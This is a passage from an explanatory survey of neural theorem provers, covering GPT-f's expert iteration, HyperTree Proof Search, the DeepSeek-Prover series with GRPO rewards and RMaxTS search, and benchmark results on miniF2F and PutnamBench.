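Most of the benefit came from having a value function rather than from the new labels. After one round of searches on Mathlib, the model proved 56.3 percent of the library's validation theorems with one attempt at each, compared with 46.7 percent for the base model. It would have reached 55.6 percent with the old labels, "proved" and "not proved".

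### Retraining compared with more searching

Extra attempts alone raise the number of theorems solved. To find out what the training added, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop in which they kept searching with the first model without retraining it.

The researchers began with about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib that already had human proofs. Over eight rounds of expert iteration, in which they retrained the model on proofs it had found, the share of validation theorems it proved in one attempt rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. The total number of theorems solved also grew considerably faster than when the model kept attempting proofs without retraining. Expert iteration uses more computation, but the researchers estimated that the model without retraining would still have solved fewer theorems if it had used the same amount on extra attempts.

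That estimate is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The totals also favour expert iteration slightly, since they combine the successes of several models. The scores of single models avoid both problems. With 64 attempts per theorem, the first model proved 72.0 percent and the last one 75.8 percent. The last model reached 70.7 percent with eight attempts, so retraining helped almost as much as an eightfold increase in attempts. Its lead over the first model shrank from 6.3 points with one attempt to 3.8 with 64.

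In the last round, more than 90 percent of the training data came from the model's own searches. By then it could prove 76.0 percent of the training theorems, up from 67.8 percent, and its proofs had shortened from an average of 4.8 tactics to 4.0.

Because these theorems had human proofs, the experiment could not show that the loop would work without them. For that, Polu and colleagues wrote a program that generates inequalities. It starts from well-known ones and combines them up to six times, for example by adding two together or multiplying them. With no combinations the result can be as simple as

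2a(a − 68) ≤ (a − 68)² + a²,

which is the fact that a square is never negative in a slightly different form. With several combinations the formula can run over many lines. They generated 800 inequalities for each number of combinations from zero to six, 5,600 in all, and gave the model no proofs of them. It did get proofs of 100 separate inequalities, all of them easy.

Expert iteration eventually proved six of the 800 hardest inequalities. Repeated attempts with the original model, without retraining, proved none. The gain is small but important, because at first there were no proofs of the hardest inequalities to train on. The model solved some only after training on proofs of easier ones.

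### Results on miniF2F

To prepare the model for competition problems, Polu and colleagues had 327 more statements formalised by hand, mostly from two textbooks for school competitions, and checked that none of them appeared in miniF2F. They ran the full loop on these statements together with the generated inequalities and Mathlib. The table gives the percentage of miniF2F's 244 test problems solved.

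| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 25.9 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| After expert iteration on Mathlib | 27.2 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| After expert iteration on all statements | 29.6 | 34.5 | 36.6 |

With 64 attempts, the full loop added three points on the test half, or about seven problems, and the new statements account for roughly half of that gain. The gain was twice as large on the validation half, from 41.2 to 47.3 percent, but the test score is the safer measure because the team followed its progress on the validation half. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), reported an improvement from 29.3 to 41.2 percent, which is the validation score with eight attempts. On the test half, the score rose from 29.2 to 34.5 percent. The earlier system had also tried only half as many tactics per search.

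The final model solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad that no earlier version had solved. It proved the one from 1964 in a single line, using `nlinarith` with the right hints. The formal version of the other, from 1961, was much easier than the original. Contestants had to find the conditions under which some equations have a certain kind of solution, while the formal version supplied the conditions and required only a proof that they are necessary. Lean's tactics can also make it easy to solve a problem that is tedious for a person. One miniF2F problem is to add up the last digits of all multiples of 3 between 0 and 50, and a tactic that computes both sides of the equation proves the answer.

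Writing statements by hand also allowed errors into them. OpenAI's announcement presented one proof, of a problem about two functions f and g, as an example of several reasoning steps in a row. The same day, Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems* on the Lean community's chat server, pointed out a typo that had put f in place of g in one assumption. The statement therefore assumed both f(x) = ax + b and f(x) = bx + a, with a and b different. Setting x = 0, as the model's proof did, gives f(0) = b and f(0) = a, so the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them. Polu agreed that the error had made the problem trivial and said that similar mistakes had happened before. Lean correctly accepted the proof, which was valid for the statement as written, so the training loop could use it like any other.

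The full training run took about 2,000 GPU-days on A100 graphics processors. The model solved only 100 of the 327 textbook problems, which suggests that too few of them were at the right difficulty for solving one to help with the next. Larger models did better on a single attempt, but they needed so much more computation per attempt that a smaller model with more attempts often solved more problems for the same total computation.

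Polu and colleagues thought their models were limited mainly by the length of the arguments they could produce. The models could rarely put together more than two or three steps that needed real mathematical ideas, and they were still far behind the best students.

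## How does HyperTree Proof Search use the checker to guide a search?

GPT-f kept its goals in a single queue and could jump from one half-finished proof to another. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) replaced the queue with a search that works on a whole candidate proof at a time. The team, mostly at Meta AI, named their prover Evariste. They took the main ideas from AlphaZero but had to change its search because proofs differ from board games.

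### Why a proof is not a board game

A prover can't list every possible tactic the way a chess program lists every legal move, because a tactic may contain any mathematical expression. A language model has to propose a sample instead. If every tactic in the sample fails, the failures give little information about what to try next.

Subgoals are a bigger problem. One can picture a proof as a game in which one player picks a tactic and the opponent picks which of the resulting subgoals to contest. AlphaZero can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, but a prover has to answer all of them, because a proof must cover every subgoal. The dangerous reply is a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to prove. Holophrasm had treated proofs as this kind of game and followed one path at a time. Most tactics leave only one or two subgoals, so it was practical for Lample and colleagues to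 follow all of them at once.

Mistakes also cost more. A weak move in Go may still lead to a win, so exploring it can be informative. A wrong tactic can leave a false subgoal, and any further work on that subgoal is wasted. The proof assistant doesn't prevent this, because it checks only that the subgoals together would imply the goal. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, give an example from optimization theory. For positive numbers u_i and v_i, the task is to prove that

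Σ (u_i · log(u_i / v_i) − u_i + v_i) ≥ 0.

The tempting step of splitting off Σ v_i and proving that each of the two sums is at least zero fails, because the other sum can be negative. For example, with a single pair u = v = 1, it equals −1. A search that takes this step will quickly prove the goal for Σ v_i but never for the other sum. The search may also get no signal that it has failed, because, as *BFS-Prover* points out, a game reaches a win or a loss, whereas a failing proof attempt can go on indefinitely.

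### Goals and tactics as a hypergraph

A hypergraph is a network in which one link can lead to several points at once. In HyperTree Proof Search, the points are goals, and each link is a triple (g, t, S), where t is a tactic applied to the goal g and S is the set of subgoals that remain. If t closes g, S is empty.

A proof is a part of the hypergraph that begins at the theorem, uses one tactic for each goal and includes every subgoal of that tactic, and in which every branch ends in an empty set of subgoals. It can't contain cycles, because a goal could then be used in its own proof. A hypergraph without cycles is a hypertree, which gives the method its name.

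For example, suppose n ≤ m and the theorem is n + k ≤ m + k. Induction on k leaves two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. *LeanTree* (2025) describes this structure as an AND-OR tree, in which proving a goal takes only one tactic that works (OR) but requires proofs of all that tactic's subgoals (AND). In the hypergraph, if two tactics lead to the same goal, one proof of that goal serves both.

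Two subgoals in Lean may contain the same placeholder for an expression the proof has yet to supply, so a choice made in one affects the other. Lample and colleagues kept such subgoals together and separated the rest. They also called Lean's kernel after every tactic to catch faulty proof terms immediately.

HyperTree Proof Search uses the proof assistant's responses to label each goal. A goal is "solved" if some tactic closes it or leaves only solved subgoals, "invalid" if every tactic the model sampled failed or led to an invalid subgoal, and "unsolved" otherwise. A solved goal has a checked proof, but an invalid goal may still be provable with a tactic the model didn't propose.

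### Selection, expansion and back-propagation

The search repeats three steps until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

The first step, selection, starts at the theorem. At each goal g it takes the tactic t with the highest value of

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t)).

Here P(t | g) is the probability the policy assigns to tactic t at goal g, N(g, t) is the number of times the search has selected that tactic there, N(g) is the total number of selections for all tactics at g, and c is a constant. Q(g, t) is the average value of the tactic so far, or 0.5 if the search has never selected it. The formula balances past success against exploration much as rlCoP's does.

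The search then moves to every subgoal that the chosen tactic leaves and applies the same rule to each. The result is a partial proof with some loose ends, which are goals that the search has not yet worked on. Proving all of them would complete the proof. (In practice the search selects several partial proofs before the network evaluates any of them. It adds temporary visits to the counts so that they don't all follow the same branch.)

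The second step is expansion. The policy proposes tactics for each unproved leaf goal, the proof assistant runs them, and the search adds the valid ones to the hypergraph along with the subgoals they produce. When several tactics produce the same subgoals, the search keeps only one. In Lean, this can be the fastest tactic.

The third step, back-propagation, passes values back up to the theorem. A newly expanded goal has the value 1 if it is solved and 0 if it is invalid. Otherwise its value v(g) is the estimate of the value function, which Lample and colleagues call the critic. Higher up, the value of a goal is the product of the values of the subgoals that the chosen tactic left:

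v(g) = v(g_1) · v(g_2) · ... · v(g_k).

For each goal g and tactic t in the partial proof, the search then adds 1 to the count N(g, t) and adds v(g) to a running total W(g, t). The average is Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t).

GPT-f also multiplied estimates, but only across subgoals produced by the same tactic. HyperTree Proof Search multiplies them across every subgoal that the partial proof still needs, so one hopeless subgoal lowers the value of the whole partial proof. Both systems assume that the chances of proving different subgoals are independent.

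Suppose that a theorem has two candidate tactics. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and c is 1. A leaves two subgoals with values of 0.8 and 0.5, so the pair is worth 0.4. B leaves one subgoal with a value of 0.45. After one visit to each tactic, the scores are

A: 0.4 + 0.6 · √2 / 2 = 0.82
B: 0.45 + 0.4 · √2 / 2 = 0.73,

and the search returns to A. On this visit it completes a proof of A's second subgoal, which the proof assistant accepts. The value of that subgoal rises from 0.5 to 1. If the first subgoal stays at 0.8, the pair is now worth 0.8, and the average for A becomes (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. The new scores are

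A: 0.6 + 0.6 · √3 / 3 = 0.95
B: 0.45 + 0.4 · √3 / 2 = 0.80,

so the search stays with A. Without the accepted proof, the pair would still be worth 0.4, A would score 0.75, and the search would turn to B.

### Training while the search runs

Evariste ran searches and trained its network at the same time, which Lample and colleagues call online training, whereas GPT-f alternated between large batches of searches and retraining. A controller handed out theorems to many provers, which ran searches and sent the results to trainers. The trainers kept updating the network, and the provers fetched the latest version every five minutes. The main Metamath run used 256 provers and 128 trainers. The policy had to learn from human proofs first, since an untrained network would never have produced a valid tactic.

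The policy then learned only from the best proof in each successful search, which was the shortest proof in Metamath and the one whose tactics ran fastest in Lean. The value function also learned from goals that the search had failed to prove. Its target was 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. For an unsolved goal that the search had visited often, the target was the average value Q of the preferred tactic. GPT-f had labelled all such goals "not proved".

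Lample and colleagues tested these choices on Metamath and on Equations, a small environment they built for proving formulas with elementary rules. Equations has no human proofs, so the network first learned from randomly generated theorems. It then trained online on 160 identities, such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh(x)³ − 3 cosh(x), given only their statements. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved, within eight attempts each for Metamath and at any point during training for Equations.

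| Version | Metamath, unseen theorems | Equations, identities |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.4 | 78.1 |
| Value function trained only on 1 and 0 | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| No value function | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| Same search settings every time | 56.2 | 73.8 |
| Policy trained on all frequently visited goals | 54.4 | 37.5 |

On Equations, a value function trained with crude labels, which counted every unfinished goal as a failure, was too pessimistic and so worked slightly worse than having no value function. The crude labels did not hurt performance on the unseen Metamath theorems.

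The method in the last row is the closest to AlphaZero's, since it trains the model to imitate the search at nodes with many visits. This works in games but did badly here, perhaps because much of a proof search is spent on branches that don't produce a proof. Training on every proof of the solved goals, including needlessly long ones, did only slightly better on Equations, at 40.6 percent.

On Equations, provers that fetched a new network every five minutes also learned faster and solved more than those that fetched one every hour or every six hours. The longer main run proved 91.3 percent of the identities, while a network without online training never passed 36 percent after a similar number of attempts. The main run also found shorter proofs over time. Its first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, and the best one it found later took 69.

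### What does 82.6 percent measure?

Before any online training, Evariste proved 65.4 percent of its Metamath validation theorems with 32 attempts at each. GPT-f had reached 56.5 percent on its own validation set after two rounds of retraining. Online training then raised Evariste's figure to 82.6 percent.

The 82.6 percent is the share of validation theorems that Evariste proved at least once during online training. It received their statements without proofs, searched for proofs repeatedly, and learned from the ones it found. The figure therefore measures how much of a fixed list of unproved statements the system can work through in a long run, not how well it would do on a new theorem. Evariste's score on a separate test set, which played no part in online training, is better evidence of that. With 32 attempts, it rose from 61.2 to 72.4 percent.

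All of these proofs still had to satisfy Metamath's rules, so practising on the statements is not cheating. The gain also came partly from retraining, not just from more attempts. In a smaller experiment on the validation theorems, a network that was never retrained levelled off at 66 percent, while one that kept learning passed 74 percent after seven days with the same number of attempts.

The comparison with GPT-f is less reliable. Rute (2022), in *Paper*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, asked whether 65.4 and 56.5 percent were comparable. GPT-f's validation theorems were a random sample, whereas Evariste's were all theorems that no other proof in the library uses. Such theorems might be harder because they tend to be recent, or easier because Metamath's contributors probably put much of the difficult work into lemmas that the final proof only has to combine.

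Polu called this a fair point but thought the Lean results mattered more. Lample replied that the team had tried both kinds of split in early experiments and seen no difference in performance, though they hadn't repeated the comparison at the end. That answers much of the objection, but the two systems also differed in their networks and pretraining data. The published ablations don't compare GPT-f's search with the new one on the same network, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point lead came from the search.

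In Lean, both systems trained on miniF2F-curriculum, a set of 327 textbook problems that Polu and colleagues had collected. GPT-f solved 100 of these training problems (31 percent), and Evariste solved 139 (42 percent) with somewhat less computation (1,620 days of A100 time against 2,000). On the unseen test half of miniF2F, with 64 attempts per problem, Evariste solved 40.6 percent and GPT-f 36.6 percent, a difference of about ten problems. Evariste had already passed GPT-f's test score after one day, when it reached 38.9 percent using 230 days of A100 time.

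Timothée Lacroix, another member of the team, wrote in the same discussion that the gap to truly insightful olympiad proofs in Lean remained large. He had believed in OpenAI's idea of a curriculum of statements, but concluded that statements alone were not enough.

### Does tree search still beat writing whole proofs?

Many later provers sample complete proofs from a language model instead of searching step by step. This is easier to set up because a general language model can do it without adaptation. Such systems have since solved nearly all of miniF2F. Kripner and Straka (2026) write in *NanoProof* that it is still an open question whether a step-by-step search with a small model can compete with the same amount of computation. Their prover, which uses the same kind of search as AlphaProof, solved 50.8 percent of miniF2F's test half with about a ninetieth of the computation that HyperTree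 Proof Search used.

Benchmark scores alone can't settle the question, because an attempt can be anything from one text to a long search. *MathAdv* (2026), for instance, compares 128 complete texts from one model with a single search of up to 100 expansions by another model.

Even step-by-step provers probably don't need the elaborate search methods of 2022. With a stronger policy, *BFS-Prover* reached 72.95 percent on miniF2F using a simple best-first search and no value function. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which added a general language model that breaks a theorem into intermediate lemmas. The successor reached 95.08 percent, about level with the best whole-proof models of the time.

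Step-by-step search may have a clearer advantage in unfamiliar mathematics. Li and colleagues tested provers of similar size on 400 theorems from optimization. A step-by-step prover with no special training in the field solved 32 percent with 32 attempts, while the best whole-proof model solved just under 20 percent with 256. An early mistake ruins a proof written all at once, whereas a step-by-step prover receives the new goal after every tactic and can adjust. But each step-by-step attempt is an entire search, so the two provers did not use equal amounts of computation.

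Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, came closer to a fair comparison. They used existing provers without changing them and gave tree search and plain sampling the same number of complete proof attempts. The tree consisted of proof plans in ordinary language. To evaluate a step in a plan, the search combined a model's rating of the step with the share of complete proofs based on it that Lean accepted. With the strongest prover, the search solved 84.2 percent of miniF2F at 32 attempts and plain sampling solved 82.4 percent. At 256 attempts, they solved 87.1 and 84.7 percent. On PutnamBench, with 128 attempts, the search solved 36 of 659 problems and sampling solved 22.

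At 32 attempts, the search also generated about a third less text in total, because proofs that followed a plan were shorter. Its gains depended on using the results of one round to decide where to focus the next. When the system drew up all its plans in a single round, it solved about 82 percent of miniF2F, no better than plain sampling. The search took about one and a half times as long because the rounds had to run one after another. This is good evidence for search guided by Lean's proof checks, but not for choosing every tactic separately, since each attempt was still a whole proof.

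In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) directly compared writing a proof one tactic at a time with attempting the whole proof. Their agent works in Rocq, another proof assistant, and can inspect earlier goals and revise any part of its script. They tested both methods on 280 lemmas from program verification, with the same token limits. With the stronger of their two language models, the agent proved 165 lemmas one tactic at a time and 168 with whole proofs, which also cost less.

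Keeping the working part of a proof made far more difference. The whole-proof agent's total fell from 168 to 105 when it had to start over after every failure. Like HyperTree Proof Search, the agent uses the proof assistant's responses to decide which unfinished work to continue, though it doesn't run a tree search.

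## How does DeepSeek-Prover use Lean's verdict as a reward?

DeepSeek-Prover is a series of models that write Lean proofs, usually as one complete text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released three versions between May 2024 and April 2025. The first trained on proofs that Lean had accepted, much as GPT-f trained on proofs that Metamath's checker had accepted. V1.5 used Lean's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it also learned from proofs that Lean rejected. V2 split hard theorems into subgoals, which gave it easier problems to learn from.

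### Translating problems by machine

Polu and colleagues had relied on people to formalise competition problems, but Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a model to translate problems in *DeepSeek-Prover*. They collected 869,659 problems from websites, mostly school and undergraduate algebra and number theory. To teach a seven-billion-parameter model to translate, they used formal statements from Mathlib paired with descriptions that GPT-4 had written in ordinary language. The model learned to recover the Lean statement from the description.

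Many of the translations were poor. Some were too easy, so the model graded every statement on a five-step scale and the team discarded those with the two lowest grades. Others had contradictory assumptions, like OpenAI's mistyped problem about f and g. In one original problem, a matrix containing the numbers a, b and c had determinant D, and the task was to prove that D² = 154. The Lean version included the assumption that the determinant was D for all non-zero a, b and c, which is impossible because the determinant changes with them. To find such statements, the team had the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, and discarded the statement if Lean accepted the derivation. The two filters left 712,073 statements.

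This check can miss contradictions, as one of the paper's examples shows. The example defines f(x) = x³ − ax − 1 and says that if f(x) ≤ 0 only for x below −1 or above 1, then a = 3. But f(0) = −1 for every a, so the condition never holds and the statement is vacuously true. The model's proof begins by setting x = 0. The impossible condition is part of the conclusion, so a test of the listed assumptions would not find it. The translation was faithful to the original problem, which already contained the mistake.

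At least a fifth of the remaining statements were false, and a prover could waste all its attempts on each of them. The system therefore searched for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped when it found either one. Both kinds of proof went into the training data. The team then retrained the model and repeated the process, including the translation.

After the first round of training, the model solved 34.0 percent of the miniF2F test set with 128 attempts per problem. The next four rounds raised this to 39.3, 41.4, 45.1 and 46.3 percent. In a separate comparison, the model solved 31.2 percent when trained on Mathlib alone and 42.6 percent when trained on the translated problems.

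Adding more proofs of the same kind eventually helped much less. The score rose from 24.2 percent with 1,000 proofs to 37.7 percent with 100,000, but only to 40.2 percent with all eight million. More attempts at test time also had little effect. The final model solved 46.3 percent of the problems with 64 attempts, already more than HyperTree Proof Search, and 50.0 percent with 65,536.

### Comparing 32 proofs of the same theorem

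For *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, released in August 2024, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on a larger collection of accepted proofs, with comments explaining the reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with Lean scoring the proofs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced GRPO for mathematics in ordinary language, using a learned reward model instead of Lean to score solutions. DeepSeek later also used GRPO for its general reasoning model R1.

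In GRPO, the model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem, and the training compares them with one another. If a group of G proofs has rewards r_1, ..., r_G, the advantage of proof i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training raises the probability of proofs with a positive advantage and lowers that of proofs with a negative one.

V1.5 used groups of 32 proofs. Suppose Lean accepts 8 of the 32. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75), or 0.433. Each accepted proof has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected proof has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. If Lean accepts only one proof, that proof gets +5.57 and the others get −0.18 each, so a rare success has a much larger effect than a common one.

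If all 32 proofs pass or all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Older methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a second network to predict the reward and compare each attempt's reward with the prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's average instead, so it does not need to train that network. However, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a proof receives the same advantage. If a proof has nine good tactics and a bad tenth, training makes all ten less likely.

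GRPO also limits how far one batch of proofs can change the model. Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its old probability. The algorithm maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in an accepted proof that started with a probability of 0.50 brings no further benefit once it passes 0.60. In a rejected proof, there is nothing to gain from pushing it below 0.40. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the one that the supervised training produced.

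### Which theorems are worth practising on?

Because only groups with mixed results teach the model anything, the choice of theorems matters a great deal. If a fraction p of a group passes, the positive advantages add up to

G · √(p(1 − p)),

and the negative ones add up to the same amount below zero. For a group of 32, the total is 16 if half the proofs pass, 13.9 if a quarter pass and 5.6 if only one does. Theorems that the model proves about half the time therefore provide the strongest signal.

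Very hard theorems usually provide no training signal. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, only 28 percent of groups will contain an accepted proof. At 0.1 percent, the figure falls to 3 percent, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

Xin and colleagues therefore kept only about 4,500 theorems, which the supervised model could prove in some attempts but not in others. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) dealt with the same problem during training by discarding every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and sampling until there was a full batch of mixed groups.

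ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a similar way of selecting training problems for a later prover. The team removed theorems that the starting model had proved more than three times in a trial, and those it could not prove with any form of prompt. They trained with a different algorithm and a reward of +1 or −1. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50 to nearly 90 percent, so problems chosen for one model soon become too easy for the next.

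Choosing problems this way makes training efficient, but it excludes the theorems that would extend the model's abilities the most. A prover needs another way to get its first proof of those theorems.

### A search bonus for new proof states

V1.5 could also search for proofs with a method called RMaxTS. Unlike HyperTree Proof Search, RMaxTS had no value function, so it favoured branches that kept producing something new.

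The model still writes a complete proof each time. If Lean reports an error, the program keeps only the tactics before the first error. Each of these tactics leads to a proof state, meaning the goals and assumptions at that point, and each new state becomes a node in the search tree. The program then selects a node and gives the model the partial proof up to that node, with Lean's description of the state added as a comment. The model writes the rest of the proof, and Lean checks it again.

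A search rewarded only by Lean's final verdict receives zero reward until it finds a complete proof, and then the search ends. RMaxTS therefore gives a branch a bonus of 1 when an attempt reaches at least one state not yet in the tree, and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from RMax, a 2002 exploration algorithm that treats unfamiliar states as if they had the highest reward.

For example, suppose the first attempt has five tactics and Lean rejects the fourth. The first three lead to new states, so the bonus is 1. A second attempt uses different tactics but passes through the same three states and fails at the same point. It adds nothing to the tree, so its bonus is 0.

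To choose where to continue, the search takes the option with the highest value of

W / N + √(2 ln N_total / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried the option, W is the sum of the bonuses from those tries, and N_total counts the tries of all options at that node. One of the options is always to write a new continuation from the node itself. New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so old bonuses make a branch look better than it now is. RMaxTS corrects for this by multiplying the weight of every earlier result by 0.99 at each new try. A result from 100 tries ago counts 37 percent as much as the latest.

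Xin and colleagues tested the parts of the method on miniF2F with 102,400 attempts per problem. Sampling without a search solved 60.2 percent of the problems. The search solved 61.1 percent without the bonus, 60.7 percent without the reduced weight for old results, and 62.7 percent with both. It solved 61.1 percent when the model didn't see Lean's description of the state. Each result comes from a single run, and the full method solved only four more problems than the version without the bonus, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain.

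With 3,200 attempts, the search solved 55.0 percent of problems, barely more than the 54.9 percent solved by plain sampling. The search cut the text generated per attempt by about half, from 496 to 245 tokens, because the model continued existing proofs instead of starting over.

The bonus goes to any step that produces a new proof state, so a pointless rearrangement of the goal receives as much as a decisive step towards a proof. Xin and colleagues suggested training a model to judge unfinished proofs, which would bring back something like the value functions of GPT-f and Evariste.

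### What did the reward add?

The table shows the percentage of problems that V1.5 solved at each stage, on the test half of miniF2F and on all 371 problems in ProofNet.

| Stage | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 57.4 | 22.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 22.6 |
| With RMaxTS as well | 63.5 | 25.3 |

The miniF2F scores in the first two rows are for up to 102,400 attempts per problem, and all three ProofNet scores are for up to 25,600. The 63.5 percent score on miniF2F is for up to 204,800 attempts, half with written reasoning and half without. With up to 102,400 attempts, the search reached 62.7 percent.

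With reinforcement learning, the model solved seven more problems on miniF2F and one fewer on ProofNet. The RMaxTS search improved the ProofNet score even without reinforcement learning. It solved 24.8 percent of ProofNet with the supervised model, only half a percentage point less than with the final model.

On the test half of ProofNet, training with the reward raised the score from 15.9 to 18.2 percent with 128 attempts, but with 25,600 attempts the models trained with and without it both solved 23.7 percent. The reinforcement learning seems to have made proofs easier to find without enabling the model to prove many new theorems. On miniF2F, though, the gain grew with the number of attempts, from 1.2 points at 128 to 2.8 points at 102,400, so it is unclear from V1.5's results whether this holds in general.

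The team also used the test half of miniF2F to choose which version of the model to keep, which could have inflated the scores. The effect was probably small, since three separate training runs differed by only 0.2 points at 128 attempts.

Supervised training improved the model much more than reinforcement learning did. With 128 attempts per problem, it raised the miniF2F score from 29.7 to 50.4 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.6 percent. Much of the supervised data came from expert iteration, which used Lean's verdicts to filter proofs, so the verdicts were more useful for filtering training data than as a reward.

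He et al. examined why GRPO might fail to help a model prove new theorems. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's supervised model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. The training clearly helped when the model had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts, the trained model did worse than the supervised model.

They found that when Lean accepted several proofs of a theorem, GRPO tended to raise the probability of those that were already likely, and almost never that of the rarest ones. Yet rare proofs matter most to a prover with many attempts. If the only proof a model can find has a probability of 1 in 500, the model has a 63 percent chance of finding it in 500 attempts. Doubling the proof's probability would raise the chance to 87 percent. Doubling a probability of 10 percent would make practically no difference over 500 attempts.

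He and colleagues corrected for this by reducing the reward for an accepted proof by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the proofs the model was most likely to write. They also made two training passes over each batch instead of one. They counted how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved during a single pass, with 32 attempts per theorem. The original model solved 7,707, the version with ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the corrected version 8,065. After a larger training run, the corrected version scored 50.6 percent on miniF2F with 128 attempts, about the same as the 51.2 percent they measured for DeepSeek's own model.

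*DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern for mathematics in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer more accurate, but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. This improves a chatbot that gives one answer, but mainly saves computation for a prover, because the checker can pick out one correct proof among thousands.

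### Splitting a theorem that the model cannot prove

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) addressed the hard theorems that give GRPO no signal. For these, it used DeepSeek-V3, a general language model with 671 billion parameters. V3 was good at planning proofs but poor at completing them in Lean, so it wrote only a plan in ordinary language and an outline in Lean.

An outline in this style for the earlier problem, which asks for a proof that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2, could look like this:

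```lean
theorem prod_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 2 * (a * b) ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` line states a subgoal. The word `sorry` makes Lean accept the line without a proof, so Lean can confirm that the theorem would follow from the subgoals before they are proved. A smaller prover, with seven billion parameters, then tries to prove each subgoal separately and can use the earlier ones as assumptions. Here it could prove h2 by expanding the square in h1. Once it has proved every subgoal, a program combines the results into a complete proof.

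The subgoals also became training problems for the small prover, both with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions. If the prover failed on a theorem but proved one of its subgoals, it could still learn from that proof. This is a curriculum like the one Polu and colleagues wanted, except that the easier problems come from the hard theorem itself.

To train the final 671-billion-parameter model, Ren and colleagues took theorems that the small prover could not prove directly but whose subgoals it had all proved. They joined each complete proof to V3's original plan. This produced only a few hundred examples, which taught the model to reason in ordinary language before writing Lean. The training data also included many accepted proofs without written reasoning.

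Reinforcement learning was the last stage. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, and Lean checked all 8,192. The reward was again mainly Lean's pass-or-fail verdict. The proofs often departed from the plans that came before them, so early in this stage the team also penalized proofs that left out planned subgoals. They report that this made the model more accurate, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

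The table shows the percentage of miniF2F's test half that the large V2 model solved.

| Attempts per problem | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| 32 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| 1,024 | 86.6 | 76.7 |
| 8,192 | 88.9 | 78.3 |

With a single attempt, V2 solved slightly more problems than V1.5 had solved with 102,400 attempts and no search. The comparison somewhat favors V2 because it is almost a hundred times larger, its attempts averaged 6,752 tokens when it reasoned first, and Ren and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark. But a V2 model the same size as V1.5, trained partly on the large model's output, solved 82.0 percent of the problems with 8,192 attempts.

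On PutnamBench, which was much harder, the large model solved 22 of 658 problems with 32 attempts each and 49 with 1,024. The small model, which wrote proofs without reasoning first, appeared to solve 13 others, though some of V2's accepted proofs later turned out to be invalid.

The published scores are for finished models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward. V2 also had a much larger base model, new training data and longer reasoning. While collecting training data, V3 and the small prover together had already solved 90.2 percent of miniF2F's validation half, and the final model solved 91.0 percent. This suggests that splitting theorems into subgoals accounted for much of V2's success, and that the later training mostly taught a single model to do what the two had done together.

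### Specialised provers since V2

V2's miniF2F score was a record in April 2025. Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same month, had reached 80.7 percent with 8,192 attempts. It was also trained to reason before writing Lean, but its training examples were built in the opposite direction, by giving a general model complete proofs and asking it to reconstruct the reasoning.

PutnamBench then became the main point of comparison. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces its leaderboard as it stood in January 2026, by which time the benchmark had grown to 672 problems. These are some of the entries:

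| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 7B version | 10 | 192 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 graphics processor |
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average, at most $1,400 |

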